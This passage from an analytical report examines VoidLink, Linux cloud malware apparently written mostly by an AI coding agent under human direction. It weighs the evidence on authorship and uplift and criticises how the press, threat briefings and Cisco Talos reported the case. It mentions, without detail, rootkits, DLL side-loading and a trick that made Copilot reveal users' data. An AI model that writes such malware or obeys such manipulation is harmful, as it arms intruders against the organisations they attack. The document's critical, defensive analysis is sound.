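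In her work on advertising fraud, she has seen campaigns grow from tens of apps to hundreds, and the apps look mass-produced and share technical features. Output on that scale can suggest AI even when no single app does. Elastic made a similar comparison on a smaller scale when it observed the same headings throughout files for different versions of Linux, though a programmer's habits could also explain them.

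Mistakes typical of AI models are probably better evidence of AI authorship than neat code is. Google was highly confident that a model had helped criminals find and exploit a flaw in an administration tool. Its reasons, as listed by SiliconANGLE (2026), included textbook formatting and detailed help menus, but also a severity score that the model had made up. A tidy programmer could have produced the formatting and menus, but would have had little reason to invent a score. IBM, by contrast, judged a script called Slopoly to be likely AI work from signs such as extensive comments, logging and error handling, which are all ordinary good practice. The closest thing to a typical AI mistake in VoidLink is the missing phase 7, but people make that kind of mistake too.

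### Faster experts or replaced expertise?

Even proof that a model wrote the code would not show what its user could have written alone. Sysdig, Downing and Elastic mostly agree about the use of AI, and disagree mainly about which kind of uplift VoidLink represents.

Sysdig's reading implies speed uplift, while Downing's implies skill uplift. The end of Elastic's analysis also implies skill uplift. The researchers conclude that people with "moderate Linux knowledge" can now produce kernel rootkits, which previously took years of experience in kernel development. They mean people who understand the ideas but could not write the code unaided.

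Elastic's evidence does not establish that VoidLink's developer was such a person. The tutorial-style comments suggest that a model wrote the code, but they would also be there if an expert had used the model. The ten attempts could mean that the developer did not understand the problem, but Elastic also says that makers of Linux rootkits have long found this problem difficult, so an expert might have needed several attempts too.

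The version history gives a better idea of the minimum the developer had to do. Someone had to decide what the rootkits should achieve, provide machines running several versions of Linux, notice when a version of a rootkit failed and reject unstable methods. This takes more work than asking for malware and accepting the answer, but it may take much less than writing kernel code by hand. A coding agent can run tests and read error messages itself, so some of this work may not have needed a person.

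Direct comparisons are scarce. For *AI malware*, Scholes (2026) interviewed Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware, about a test he had run on himself. When he used AI as an experienced malware developer, he worked a little faster but found no new techniques. When he acted as a novice, his malware tended not to work. That favours Sysdig's reading, but an expert pretending to be a novice is a poor substitute for a real one. Scholes also does not say which models Hutchins used, or whether he used a coding agent that could test its own work. Models have improved since the interview in April 2026, so the novice result may be out of date.

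In an episode of The CyberWire's *Only Malware in the Building* (2026), the threat researcher Selena Larson described both kinds of author in other cases. She had seen AI-written malware whose developers clearly did not know what they were doing, and fairly good developers who produced and revised their malware much faster.

VoidLink's developer was probably not a novice, because somebody made sensible choices about design and stability over many versions, and the result worked. How much of the kernel programming the developer could have done alone is unknown. Skill uplift is most plausible there, because kernel programming is the most specialised part of the project. Downing's broader conclusion, that the barrier to malware of this quality has dropped, may well be true, but leftover log messages are not good evidence for it.

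### The version history and the week

Elastic repeats Check Point's claim that a single developer went from concept to a working implant in under a week. It does not check that claim against its own files, and it refers to "the developers" in the rest of its analysis.

Dates for the files might have helped test the claim, but Elastic published none. The only full date in its analysis is 12 March 2026, on a detection rule that Elastic wrote. The version numbers show the order of the ten attempts but not how long they took. The order of the generations is partly an inference. Elastic treats the CentOS 7 version as the earliest, but it is the longest of the three stand-alone files and has some functions that the others lack, so the developer might have adapted newer code for older machines.

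By 16 January, 50 days after the earliest plan, Sysdig's researchers had a compiled copy of the component that took ten attempts, including the comment explaining why the developer had adopted it. If work on the rootkits began with the plan, the developer and the model had a usable version of that component within about seven weeks, which is still fast.

It is unclear when the developer built the rootkits. If it was before 27 November, some of the hardest work was already done when the week began. Check Point thought the earlier codebase was minimal, which is evidence against this, although the rootkits could have been a separate project. If all the attempts fell within the week, the pace was remarkable but possible, since a coding agent can write a program of this length in minutes. Testing would have taken longer, particularly if a faulty version crashed the machine.

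The attempts may also have continued after 4 December, while Check Point was watching VoidLink gain new functions. In that case, the first working implant had an early version of the rootkits or none at all. This seems the most natural reading, and it fits Check Point's original claim about a first functional implant.

Nobody has shown that the rootkits took less than a week to build, which matters because they added a lot to VoidLink's reputation. Downing thought they were perhaps its most technically impressive feature, and Sysdig put them in the title of its analysis.

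## How the press reported it

Most articles about Check Point's finding came out within days of its announcement on 20 January 2026, mainly in security and technology publications. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist also covered it, as did the digital policy site Digital Watch, in *Advanced Linux malware framework VoidLink likely built with AI*.

Most reporters worked from Check Point's technical report and company blog, but some relied on other news coverage. Bill Toulas covered the finding for BleepingComputer, a security news site, and the opening of his article appears in Jasper_The_Rasper's forum post, *VoidLink cloud malware shows clear signs of being AI-generated* (2026). Techzine's *As VoidLink proves, malware is becoming AI-driven* credits BleepingComputer for part of its account, and SC Media's *AI shows hand in VoidLink malware development* briefly summarizes BleepingComputer's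 report. The two sentences SC Media quotes from Eli Smadja, a group manager at Check Point Research, also appear in the company's written report.

### Nine articles compared

The articles vary in how much they add to Check Point's account. *VoidLink shows how one developer used AI to build a powerful Linux* (Paganini, 2026) relied largely on long quotations from the report. CyberInsider and TechRadar's *Hackers have finally made sophisticated AI generated malware* paraphrased it. Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026) added a comparison with a spying campaign that Anthropic had reported in November 2025. Ansaldo, writing for Security Buzz on 24 February, could also draw on Ontinue's analysis.

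| Article | Lone developer only "likely"? | Wording of "first" | Developer already skilled? | No attacks seen? | Outside voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News | Hedged as "assessed" | "One of the first instances" | Yes, citing Sysdig | Yes | Group-IB and Craig Jones, on AI crime in general |
| TechRadar | No | "Finally", in the headline | Yes | Not mentioned | None |
| Calcalist | No | "First documented case", credited to Check Point | Yes, in a quotation | Not mentioned | None |
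| Techzine | No | "For the first time, there is convincing evidence" | Yes | Not mentioned | None |
| Security Boulevard | In a quotation | "An early example" | Yes, in a quotation | Yes | Anthropic's report on another case |
| Paganini | Yes | "First evidence based case", in a quotation | Yes, in a quotation | Not mentioned | None |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Yes | No "first", but a "watershed moment" | Yes, in a quotation | Not mentioned | None |
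| CyberInsider | Hedged as "believed" | "First convincingly documented case" | Not mentioned | No, suggests deployment or testing | None |
| Ansaldo | No | A predicted threshold "has now been crossed" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio |

Seven of the nine reports described VoidLink's developer as capable, often in Check Point's own words. On this point the press was more careful than its headlines suggest. However, The Hacker News added that AI gave individuals what had been available "only to nation-state adversaries", while Check Point had used the broader term "high-resource threat actors", which would include rich criminal groups.

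Only The Hacker News mentioned Sysdig's analysis, the one independent examination of VoidLink available on 20 January. It wrote that Check Point's report backed up Sysdig's hypothesis. The two companies did agree that AI was involved, but the article did not mention that they disagreed about how much of the work the AI had done.

Reports differed on whether VoidLink had been used in attacks. The Hacker News wrote that nobody had observed any real-world infections, which was accurate when published. Security Boulevard wrote that VoidLink "never was used in active attacks", a stronger claim that follows Check Point's company blog. The more cautious wording held up better when Cisco Talos reported victims in the technology and financial sectors three weeks later.

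CyberInsider, by contrast, took the samples on VirusTotal as a sign of "real-world deployment or testing". Testing is more likely. On the podcast Cybersecurity Today, the Check Point researcher who found VoidLink said that malware developers often upload their own programs to see how many antivirus engines detect them. He added that an upload could also come from a victim, and the file alone does not show who uploaded it.

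### "First" and "one of the first"

Check Point published two versions of its claim about how new VoidLink was. The company blog called it "one of the first known examples", while Check Point Research called it "the first evidently documented case". Which version readers saw depended partly on which text the reporter used. The Hacker News called VoidLink "one of the first instances" of advanced malware largely generated by AI, which looks more careful than its competitors' wording but is almost the same as the blog's.

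The two phrases are compatible, since VoidLink can be the first well-documented case and still be one of several that exist. Coverage can mislead when it keeps "first" but drops the qualifier about evidence or quality. Techzine and CyberInsider kept the reference to convincing evidence. Calcalist kept "documented" but described the category as advanced malware "developed using AI", which is broader than malware that AI wrote almost entirely and makes "first" a bigger claim. *How AI built VoidLink malware in just seven days* (Gülen, 2026) stayed closer to the narrower category with "predominantly authored".

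Podcasts varied as much as the articles. The host of Cybersecurity Today said VoidLink "certainly wasn't the first malware" written with AI, but called it one of the first clearly documented advanced cases. IBM's *The newest AI malware vs. 40 years of hacker culture* said it "might just be the first thoroughly documented case".

### How much the AI did

Some who retold the story also dropped the "almost" from "almost entirely", which left out the developer's share of the work. The episode notes for Security Conversations' *Cheap, AI-generated zero-days and the real meaning of 'advanced' malware* (2026) describe a framework "created entirely by AI". In her November interview with Zorz, Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security still used VoidLink as her example of malware "written fully by AI".

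TechRadar wrote the opposite, that VoidLink "isn't a fully AI generated malware". It appears to have garbled Check Point's remark that VoidLink was not "a fully AI-orchestrated attack". Check Point was distinguishing AI that builds a tool from AI that carries out a break-in. TechRadar turned this into a statement about who wrote the code, then predicted that AI agents would soon develop complex malware autonomously.

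Check Point used the phrase "little room for doubt" about the match between the source code and the leaked coding rules, but Techzine applied it to the replication, which is weaker evidence of where VoidLink came from.

Two smaller changes made the achievement sound more impressive. Paganini wrote that VoidLink was "fully functional" in under a week, but Check Point had claimed only a first functional implant in that time. CyberInsider wrote that it was built "from the ground up", although the developer had started from a small existing codebase.

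### Fifty hours a week

TechRadar's headline compares VoidLink to the work of three development teams "working 50 hours a week". Neither the body of the article nor the text of Check Point's report contains the 50-hour figure. It could plausibly come from a translated development plan that the report reproduces as an image, since such a plan might include weekly hours, but TechRadar does not give a source.

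Even if the figure comes from the plan, it doesn't measure real work, because a language model invented the teams and so would also have invented their working hours. The headline is also ambiguous, so readers couldn't tell from it how much labour AI had saved. If each of the three teams put in 50 hours a week in total, 30 weeks would come to 4,500 hours, a little over two years' work for one full-time programmer. If each team had four people working 50 hours each, the total would be 18,000 hours.

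### Thirty weeks and a threshold

Writers also disagreed about the length of the plan. Paganini combined Check Point's two figures as 20–30 weeks, and Techzine gave sixteen to thirty.

Ansaldo made a more serious mistake. He wrote that the exposed materials "spanned more than 30 weeks of project artifacts", as if the files had accumulated over that time. Thirty weeks of files ending on 4 December would mean the project started in early May 2025, but the earliest planning document dates from 27 November. He then wrote that the developer finished the work in under a week, which makes sense only if the 30 weeks were a forecast.

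Ansaldo is careful to attribute his opening claim, that one operator may now rival a development team, to "two recent investigations" rather than assert it himself. But he does not mention that a third company, Cisco Talos, had suggested two weeks earlier that teams had developed VoidLink. That suggestion bears directly on whether a single operator had crossed any threshold.

The omission made VoidLink sound more alarming in one respect and less in another. Talos had found real victims, which would have strengthened Downing's argument that the malware was dangerous. But Talos had also called VoidLink a proof of concept, with a qualification, which would have complicated his statement that "VoidLink is not described as a proof of concept".

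### One company's report and the firms that sell defences

In January, nearly all the coverage relied on one company's reading of files it had found itself. None of the nine articles quotes an independent specialist on whether the evidence supports the claims of a single developer and a one-week timeline. The Hacker News came closest by including the security company Group-IB and Craig Jones, a former director of cybercrime at INTERPOL, but both spoke about AI crime in general. Group-IB's main figure was a 371% rise since 2019 in dark-web forum posts containing AI keywords, which measures how much criminals talk about AI.

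Check Point also sells protection against malware. Its blog post ends by recommending "prevention-first" strategies, real-time threat intelligence and security tools that adapt at machine speed. The host of Cybersecurity Today raised this conflict of interest with the company's researchers. He called their title "a pretty bold claim" and said his audience was very suspicious of vendors, though he thought research teams were largely independent of sales. The researcher who found VoidLink acknowledged that his work also improves the company's products. Some of the media depend on the same industry. Material Security, which protects email and cloud accounts, sponsored the Security Conversations episode.

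The commercial interest is clearest in the February coverage. Ansaldo and Infosecurity Magazine both quoted Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of Acalvio, who recommended decoy systems that exploit a language model's tendency to hallucinate. But VoidLink's implant is an ordinary compiled program that contains no language model, so it can't hallucinate. Such decoys might work in a different case, against an intruder who uses an AI agent to run the attack.

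Check Point's interest in alarming customers does not make its finding false, and its first account, which attributed VoidLink to skilled Chinese-affiliated developers, would have served the same interest. The stronger evidence is that Downing and Elastic Security Labs examined code themselves and also found signs of AI. Elastic called Check Point's evidence "compelling". These companies sell security too, but they compete and can gain from correcting each other, and the accounts from Sysdig and Talos did differ from Check Point's.

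That reply is convincing on AI authorship, but much less so on the claims of a lone developer and a single week, which neither analysis tested. The press therefore depended most on Check Point for those two details, which made the best headlines.

### Sceptics

None of the specialists named in this coverage disputed that AI wrote much of VoidLink, but some of the coverage questioned its importance. IBM's podcast introduced the subject by asking whether the arrival of AI-generated malware mattered "all that much". Enterprise Security Tech argued that AI was not "creating elite attackers overnight" and that VoidLink had rough edges an experienced developer would normally remove, though it still expected more custom implants.

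The host of Cybersecurity Today introduced VoidLink as a worrying case of "originality and technical innovation", but the Check Point researcher told him that the framework contained no new technique. The researcher said it stood out for its engineering, its many features and its focus on cloud systems and on evading Linux security products.

Marcus Hutchins is the most prominent critic of claims about AI malware in general, although he does not mention VoidLink in his interview with Scholes. His employer, Expel, also sells security services. One of his complaints is that people repeat claims without checking them. A research paper carrying a prominent institution's name claimed that the WannaCry ransomware was AI-powered, although the attack took place in 2017, and executives used the paper to justify spending before it was retracted. The coverage of VoidLink contained nothing that bad,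 and other researchers did check the central finding.

Hutchins also argues that attackers were never limited by how much malware they could produce, since they already controlled millions of machines before AI. He adds that models tend to choose the most common way of doing something malicious, which is also the way defenders detect most often. VoidLink's lack of new techniques fits this argument, but the attention given to avoiding detection does not. The claim in the interview that language models cannot plan is also hard to reconcile with VoidLink, since a model wrote its development plan.

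Scholes sums up the change as "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling", meaning that more people can do ordinary things while the best attackers gain no new powers. VoidLink doesn't fit either half well. If Check Point is right, AI gave someone who was already skilled the output of a team, which is scale uplift. Hutchins also points out that attackers were getting into networks very easily before AI. This applies to VoidLink, which is useful only to attackers who have already got in.

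## Ankura CTIX and other threat-intelligence briefings

A threat-intelligence briefing is a regular digest of newly reported threats for organisations. Security companies publish far more research than one team can read, so compilers pick a few reports and shorten each to a paragraph or a page. Readers include technical staff deciding what to patch or search for, and managers who will probably never open the original research. CERT-EU, which protects the networks of the EU's institutions, wrote *Cyber Brief 26-02* (2026) for "political leadership and senior management", using only open sources.

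Ankura's Cyber Threat Investigations and Expert Services (CTIX) team publishes the CTIX FLASH Update twice a week. Each issue takes three or four minutes to read and covers malware, the people behind attacks, and software flaws. In National Law Review's *Ankura Cyber Threat Investigations and Expert Services*, a reprint of one issue's introduction, Ankura calls the contents "leads" gathered over the past few days and offers more context by email. So Ankura does not present the update as a substitute for the research, though a busy reader may well use it as one.

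### The item of 20 January

Ankura first described VoidLink as an advanced, modular tool for controlling cloud machines, stealing credentials and hiding from administrators. It said that nobody had yet observed VoidLink in active attacks, and that experts thought it might be used for long-term espionage or "commercial cyber operations".

Most of this matches Check Point's first report, with two small differences. Ankura presented VoidLink as the work of cybercriminals, whereas Check Point had left open whether it might be a legitimate testing tool. Check Point also used "commercial" to mean that someone might sell the framework or build it for a customer, while Ankura's phrase could equally describe attacks carried out for profit.

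The headline mentioned AI only because the same item also covered a way to trick Microsoft's Copilot assistant into revealing users' data. Ankura did not mention that AI might have helped write VoidLink. Sysdig had suggested this four days earlier, but Check Point announced its own finding only on the day the issue came out, so the omission is understandable.

### The item of 23 January, claim by claim

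Three days later, Ankura used VoidLink as its leading example of a "concerning trend" in which individual hackers use AI to make sophisticated malware. It listed three news articles on VoidLink as its sources, from BleepingComputer, The Hacker News and The Register, but not Check Point's report.

The central sentence of Ankura's briefing credits one person with having "almost entirely created" VoidLink, with help from AI, in under seven days. Check Point Research had reported that AI wrote almost all of it, "likely under the direction of a single individual". Ankura applies "almost entirely" to the person instead of the AI and drops "likely". It therefore overstates the certainty that one person was responsible and understates how much the AI did, which was the main news in Check Point's report.

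Ankura lost the "likely" when it combined its three press sources, all of which had a qualification in the first sentence or two. BleepingComputer's article, as reposted by Jasper_The_Rasper, opens by saying that one person is "believed" to have developed VoidLink. The Hacker News used "assessed", and The Register kept "likely", according to the excerpt in Briefly's *An AI wrote VoidLink, the cloud-targeting Linux malware*.

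Ankura also applied the one-week timeline to the whole framework, without the qualification in earlier coverage. The Hacker News had quoted Check Point's phrase about a first functional implant, and BleepingComputer had written of "a functional iteration".

Ankura also left out the developer's existing skill, although The Hacker News had quoted Sysdig on this and BleepingComputer had repeated Check Point's opinion that VoidLink's makers were proficient in several programming languages. This is the most serious omission because it makes a case of speed or scale uplift look like skill uplift, which changes who readers think they should worry about.

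Ankura's first item and The Hacker News both reported that no attacks had been observed, but Ankura omitted this from its second item. Cisco Talos reported victims less than three weeks later, so a reader who assumed that VoidLink was already in use would have been right, but nothing in Ankura's listed VoidLink sources justified that assumption on 23 January.

"Minimal resources" is a reasonable guess. Eli Smadja of Check Point had told The Hacker News that such a project used to need coordinated teams and significant resources, and one person with a paid coding agent is cheap by comparison. But nobody had worked out what VoidLink cost, and the guess excludes any money or time the developer had already spent on learning the necessary skills and on the code and design that existed before the week began.

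The claim of a "trend" has less support. Ankura cited "recent reports", but its three VoidLink articles all describe one company's research into one framework, which both The Hacker News and Check Point had presented as something new. These sources did not document a trend, though there may have been one in January 2026.

Ankura ended with a warning, attributed to unnamed "experts", that lone actors and smaller groups could now make malware that rivals that of large criminal organisations. The Hacker News is a likely source for at least the tone. It included general remarks on AI crime from Group-IB, which said criminal skills were becoming services for "anyone with a credit card", and from Craig Jones, who said attackers could buy what once took skilled operators. The closest statement in Check Point's report is that AI can build frameworks resembling those of experienced threat groups,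 but the report limits this to "individual experienced threat actors or malware developers", a condition Ankura left out.

Check Point had done some of this generalising itself when it told defenders in its blog post that AI "lowers the barrier to high-complexity attacks". Readers could draw much the same conclusion about novices from that. Someone compiling a briefing quickly could reasonably have taken Ankura's last sentence as a summary of what the researchers believed.

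### PDFSider

Ankura's second example, introduced with the word "similarly", was PDFSider, a Windows backdoor. Attackers deliver it through DLL side-loading, in which they make a genuine PDF program load their malicious file. The backdoor then runs mostly in memory and gives them an encrypted channel into the machine.

No source that Ankura could have used seems to connect PDFSider's development with AI. The original analysis, Resecurity's *PDFSIDER Malware*, mentions AI only once, claiming without evidence that AI coding has made it easier for criminals to find vulnerable software to exploit. That claim is about choosing a program to abuse, not developing the malware. SecurityWeek's *APT-Grade PDFSider Malware Used by Ransomware Groups*, one of the articles on Ankura's list, does not mention AI.

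PDFSider is also a poor example of what individuals can do. Resecurity reports that several ransomware actors were already using it, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New “PDFSider” Malware Used to Breach Major Enterprises* (2026) names the Qilin group among them. Resecurity does not say who wrote it. (ThaiCERT's headline has a lost qualification of its own, since the large company in Resecurity's investigation had stopped the intrusion.)

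Ankura did not explicitly claim that AI wrote PDFSider. Its headline was "Rising Threats of AI-Generated Malware and Stealthy Cyber Attacks", and PDFSider could be an example of the stealthy attacks. But Ankura then discussed "these tools" together and turned immediately to the spread of AI, so most readers would probably have thought the item described two examples of AI-built malware when there was only one.

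I suspect the format largely explains this. In its issues of 20 and 23 January and 10, 13, 20 and 24 February, Ankura put two separate malware stories under one headline, often with a shared lesson. On 24 February, it paired the spyware Predator with an unrelated remote-access program and concluded that cybercriminals are getting better at hiding, although Predator comes from Intellexa, a company that sells spyware. Two stories from the same week seldom have much in common, so a sentence that covers both has to be vague.

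### After the Talos report

Cisco Talos published its findings about VoidLink's victims on 10 February. Ankura's issue of the same day unsurprisingly does not mention them, though it cites Talos on a different spying tool. The issues of 13, 20 and 24 February do not mention VoidLink or UAT-9921 either. A subscriber who relied on these issues would still have had only the January account, in which VoidLink was a lone hacker's project and nobody had reported an attack.

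Ankura continued to cover AI. On 13 February it covered Google's report on state-backed hackers' use of Google's Gemini model, including malware that Google suspected was the work of "a small group or singular actor". Ankura presented this as a suspicion and gave the reason for it. The passage appeared in the section on threat actors, where each story gets a full paragraph. On 24 February Ankura reported Amazon's finding that someone with limited technical ability had used AI to break into many firewalls. This case is closer than VoidLink to January's warning about weaker attackers, though it involved running attacks rather than building a framework.

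### Other briefings and a database

Thales' *Weekly Summary Cyberattacks january 15-21* (2026) ran a short item one day after Check Point's announcement, under the title of Check Point's report. It still included the important qualification that AI had helped "a capable individual rather than inexperienced actors". A week later, Clark, in *This Week’s Top Cybersecurity and Dark Web Stories*, a digest from the company Searchlight Cyber, called VoidLink the first "wholly original" sophisticated malware developed by AI. But VoidLink grew from an existing codebase, and its plugin system resembles Cobalt Strike's.

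Briefings that work from the original research can also lose its caveats. On 19 February, the weekly newsletter from the financial centre Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM, 2026) covered the Talos report for the firms that ADGM's regulator supervises. Cisco Talos had only medium confidence that UAT-9921 had been active since 2019, and added that the group had not necessarily used VoidLink throughout. ADGM stated the date as fact and mentioned it in the same line as the use of VoidLink servers, which makes the framework appear seven years old. It also left out the possibility that the activity was an authorised security exercise, though careful readers can find these details in the Talos report, which the newsletter linked to.

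S2W's *VoidLink* (2026), a public summary published by the South Korean security company on 25 February, handled the timeline better than Ankura did. It described the single week as an estimate and applied it to functional malware. It credited the developer with leading the planning, a somewhat larger role than Check Point described, and the AI with most of the code. But it also described a "frequent trend" of malware developers using AI in this way without naming a second case, and it did not mention victims, although the Talos report had come out two weeks earlier. It counted 35 plugins, while Check Point saw 37 in the dashboard. The lower figure may come from the list at the end of Check Point's first report, which has 35 entries.

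The shortest account is in Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE. *UAT-9921* is a single paragraph credited to MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat data. It calls the intruders "China-nexus", while Talos had said only that they knew Chinese. It lists AI-assisted development among the group's characteristics, although Talos was unsure how separate the developers and the intruders were and saw no sign that the intruders used AI in their break-ins. It also lists connected devices and critical infrastructure as targets, which Talos had mentioned only as places where Linux is common.

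These errors may matter more than Ankura's because people stop reading a briefing after a few days, while analysts consult a catalogue for years, often to decide whether a new intrusion belongs to a known group.

| Item | AI's part | Who made VoidLink | Attacks | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankura, 20 January | Not mentioned | "Cybercriminals" | None seen | "Proactive security measures" |
| Ankura, 23 January | "Assistance" | One person, as fact | Not mentioned for VoidLink | None |
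| ADGM, 19 February | Sped up development | Not stated | Yes, by UAT-9921 | Five measures |
| S2W, 25 February | Wrote most of the code | Developers in China | Not mentioned | Detect by behaviour |
| Malpedia | Sped up development | Apparently the intruders | Yes | None |

### What a defender could do with each item

After reading Ankura's first item, a company with Linux servers in a large commercial cloud could reasonably have looked up Check Point's report, searched its machines for the files listed there, and checked which passwords and access keys an intruder on one server could reach. Because there were no known attacks, it could have done this over the following weeks rather than as an emergency.

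The second item gives a defender much less to do about VoidLink. It might lead a security team to stop assuming that only large groups produce well-made custom tools. If many more people can write their own malware, lists of known malicious files become less useful, and it makes sense to put more effort into spotting suspicious behaviour. But the item does not include that conclusion, and one case was weak evidence for shifting a budget. The PDFSider half was more urgent because attackers were already using it. They posed as technical support and asked staff to open Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program, so a company could have restricted that program and warned its employees the same day.

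VoidLink's debugging messages made it easy to recognise in early 2026, but S2W expected the developer to remove them, so it told defenders to look for behaviour as well as known patterns. ADGM recommended separating parts of the network, watching outgoing traffic and fixing the kind of Java flaw that UAT-9921 had exploited. The first two measures would help against almost any intruder, and only the Java advice comes from this case. Malpedia names the affected software, Apache Dubbo, so a company that runs it could act at once, whoever wrote VoidLink.

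## Cisco Talos: earlier victims and an established group of intruders

On 10 February 2026, Boyd, Malhotra and colleagues at Cisco Talos gave the first public account of intruders using VoidLink against real targets, in *New threat actor, UAT-9921, leverages VoidLink framework in campaigns*. Talos calls the intruders UAT-9921.

Cisco Talos has high confidence that UAT-9921 gets into servers either by using a password it already has or by exploiting a flaw in the way some Java programs handle incoming data. The intruders then install VoidLink, run its C2 software on the hacked servers, and use those servers to look for more machines inside and outside the victim's network. Most known victims were technology companies and a few were in financial services, though Talos gives no number beyond "multiple". The intruders scanned whole blocks of 256 addresses at a time, so Talos doubts they were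 choosing particular targets.

Talos was surer of some findings than others, and several bear directly on what Check Point had reported in January.

| Finding | How Talos put it | Check Point in January |
|---|---|---|
| UAT-9921 gets in with existing passwords or through Java flaws | High confidence | No infections seen |
| It has been active since at least 2019 | Medium confidence | No mention of earlier activity |
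| Victims date from September 2025 to January 2026 | Stated as fact | Development "likely" began in late November |
| The operators have source code for some modules | Stated as fact | Source code lay on an exposed server |
| They do not use AI in the intrusions | "Does not seem" to | AI built the tool but did not run an attack |
| Teams developed VoidLink | "Seems to be split" | Probably one person, with teams invented by a model |
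| The activity may be an authorised test | "Cannot discount" it | VoidLink may be a legitimate testing tool |

The finding about AI fits the January account well. UAT-9921 broke in by ordinary methods and scanned networks with the free tool Fscan, so any AI uplift was in making the malware. Talos expected this to change and described a future C2 server on which an AI agent would prepare new tools while the operator was still exploring the network.

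The 2019 date matters because people with six years' experience of break-ins are not newcomers whom AI has made dangerous. But Talos does not explain what connects the older activity to the people who used VoidLink, and it says they may not have had VoidLink for most of that time. Talos gave the date with medium confidence but soon stated it as fact in its weekly newsletter, as did Paganini (2026) in *New threat actor UAT-9921 deploys VoidLink against enterprise sectors*. Neither mentioned that the activity might be an authorised test.

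The evidence that UAT-9921 knows Chinese is also partly indirect. Talos cites the language of the framework, the comments in its code and the planning done with the AI coding tool, all of which is evidence about whoever developed VoidLink. Someone who uses a Chinese-language dashboard presumably reads Chinese, but the comments and plans are evidence about the intruders only if they also wrote the malware. Talos acknowledges that it does not know how separate the developers and intruders were.

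### Victims before the start date

Talos's account of intruders using VoidLink in September conflicts with the date Check Point took from the leaked files, which has the developer starting work only in late November. Talos reconciles the two by supposing that the leaked files describe the development of version 2.0, while the intruders were still using version 1.0.

Talos does not describe a sample of version 1.0 or explain how it dated the September infections. The text of Check Point's January reports doesn't give an overall version number for VoidLink, so Talos presumably took "2.0" from the planning documents that Check Point reproduced as images, or from its own material. The project's other version numbers don't clarify this, since most of the plugins Check Point Research listed have "v3" in their names and the newest rootkit Elastic Security Labs found was called v5.

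Check Point neither accepted nor rejected the explanation. Pedro Drimel Neto, who leads its malware analysis, told The Hacker News (2026) that the company had seen no evidence of VoidLink in use in September or of activity since 2019, and could not verify activity outside its own data. The lack of sightings is weak evidence against Talos's account, because the two companies have different data.

An earlier version is plausible, since the developer gave the model an existing architecture file and some code. But Check Point Research inferred that this code was minimal and called it a "thin skeleton", which seems too little for malware that intruders were already using against several companies. Version 1.0 may have been larger than Check Point thought, or the developer may have shown the model only part of it. The starting code may also have been unrelated to version 1.0.

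A simpler explanation would not need two versions. The "VoidLink-related victims dating back to September" that Talos describes could include servers that UAT-9921 broke into in September and infected with VoidLink months later. Talos's remark about version 1.0 suggests that it meant something else, but an outsider cannot rule out this explanation without dated samples.

### What is left of the week

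Check Point Research wrote in January that one person had probably taken VoidLink "from concept to a working, evolving reality" in less than a week. If version 1.0 existed, the developer would already have had a working predecessor by late November, and perhaps some knowledge of how it had performed in real networks. Deciding what a program should do and finding out which designs fail are a large part of making it. The week would then be the time it took to rewrite VoidLink with a coding agent, rather than to develop it from a concept.

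That would still be a fast rewrite, so the evidence for speed uplift mostly holds. The case for skill uplift depends on how the developer wrote version 1.0, which nobody has reported. If they wrote it by hand, they could already make malware of this kind without AI, and the case would be much weaker. If they used a coding agent for it too, AI's share of the work would be as large as Check Point thought, but the work would have taken longer.

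The two versions also make it harder to judge VoidLink's quality from its victims. If they all had version 1.0, their infections are evidence that an earlier VoidLink worked in real networks, but only indirect evidence about the version built with TRAE. The activity continued into January, when version 2.0 existed, but Talos does not say that any victim had it. If none did, that might explain why Talos reported months of victims and still called VoidLink a "proof of concept". But Talos's stated reason for that phrase was Check Point's reported timeline, so the phrase is a poor independent check on whether VoidLink was ready for use.

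### Where "around two months" comes from

Talos refers to a "reported development timeline of around two months", so the figure probably comes from another source, most likely Check Point's account, though Talos does not name one. The earliest plan is dated 27 November, and Check Point announced its findings about AI on 20 January, 54 days later. During that time VoidLink gained new components and its C2 servers, and became a nearly complete platform.

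If this is where the figure comes from, two months and one week are compatible, since the first working implant was ready after a week and most of the framework was in place after two months. The gap between the September victims and the November plan is also about two months, but Talos was the first to report those victims, so "reported" would be an odd word for it.

Two months is a fairer figure than one week for the time it took to develop the framework that Check Point described in January, but it excludes the work on version 1.0. If intruders had VoidLink by the end of September, work on it had lasted more than three months by mid-January, plus the time it took to write the first version.

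### Was the developer alone?

Talos wrote that VoidLink's development "seems to be split into teams" but gave no evidence. It may have taken the idea from the leaked plan, which assigns the work to three teams. Talos had clearly considered that plan, because it cites the planning as a reason to think UAT-9921 knows Chinese. If so, Talos treated as real the teams that Check Point believed a language model had invented. Talos may have had other evidence from the intrusions, but it has not published any, so the remark is only weak evidence against a single developer.

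Talos found that the intruders had tools for controlling implants without the C2 server and the source code of VoidLink's kernel modules, which is a better reason to doubt that the developer worked in isolation. The source code is the weaker evidence, because Sysdig found rootkit source code inside one of the implants, where a technically capable user could have extracted it. The tools are harder to explain without some contact between the intruders and the developer, because whoever made them had to know how the implants communicate.

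Elastic later found a control script of this kind among the leaked rootkit files. One version can search for a rootkit whose access settings have changed, and Elastic suggested that "a previous operator" might have changed them. The search function could therefore mean that several people were using VoidLink, or that one person had infected many machines and might forget their settings.

At least three arrangements fit these findings.

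- **The developer carried out the intrusions alone.** This would account for the source code and the tools, and it would be the strongest case for what one person can do with AI. UAT-9921 is only a label for a pattern of activity, and Talos has not published anything that shows how many people are behind it. However, Talos writes of "operators", and VoidLink has separate permissions for a "SuperAdmin", an "Operator" and a "Viewer", which someone working alone would hardly need.

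- **The developer supplied the intruders.** Check Point Research had already suggested that VoidLink might be a product for sale or a commission for one customer, and the user roles would suit either. Software sellers usually keep their source code to themselves, but a developer working for one customer might hand it over.

- **The developer belonged to the group.** The shared code and tools would then need no further explanation, and VoidLink would be a new tool for people who had been breaking into networks for years. One person could still have directed the AI, but with colleagues who found victims, tried out the malware and reported what went wrong.

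Strangers could also have copied VoidLink from the open directory that Check Point found. That might explain some later use, but not victims in September, because the leaked plans did not exist yet.

The published evidence does not settle whether one person or several were behind VoidLink. It seems somewhat more likely that several people were involved, mainly because of the 2019 date and the user roles, but neither is strong evidence. Talos has only medium confidence in the date, and a language model asked to design a professional dashboard might well add user roles that nobody needed. If there was a group, AI may have spared it the cost of a programming team. That would be a real change, but a smaller one than AI allowing an individual to do without a group.

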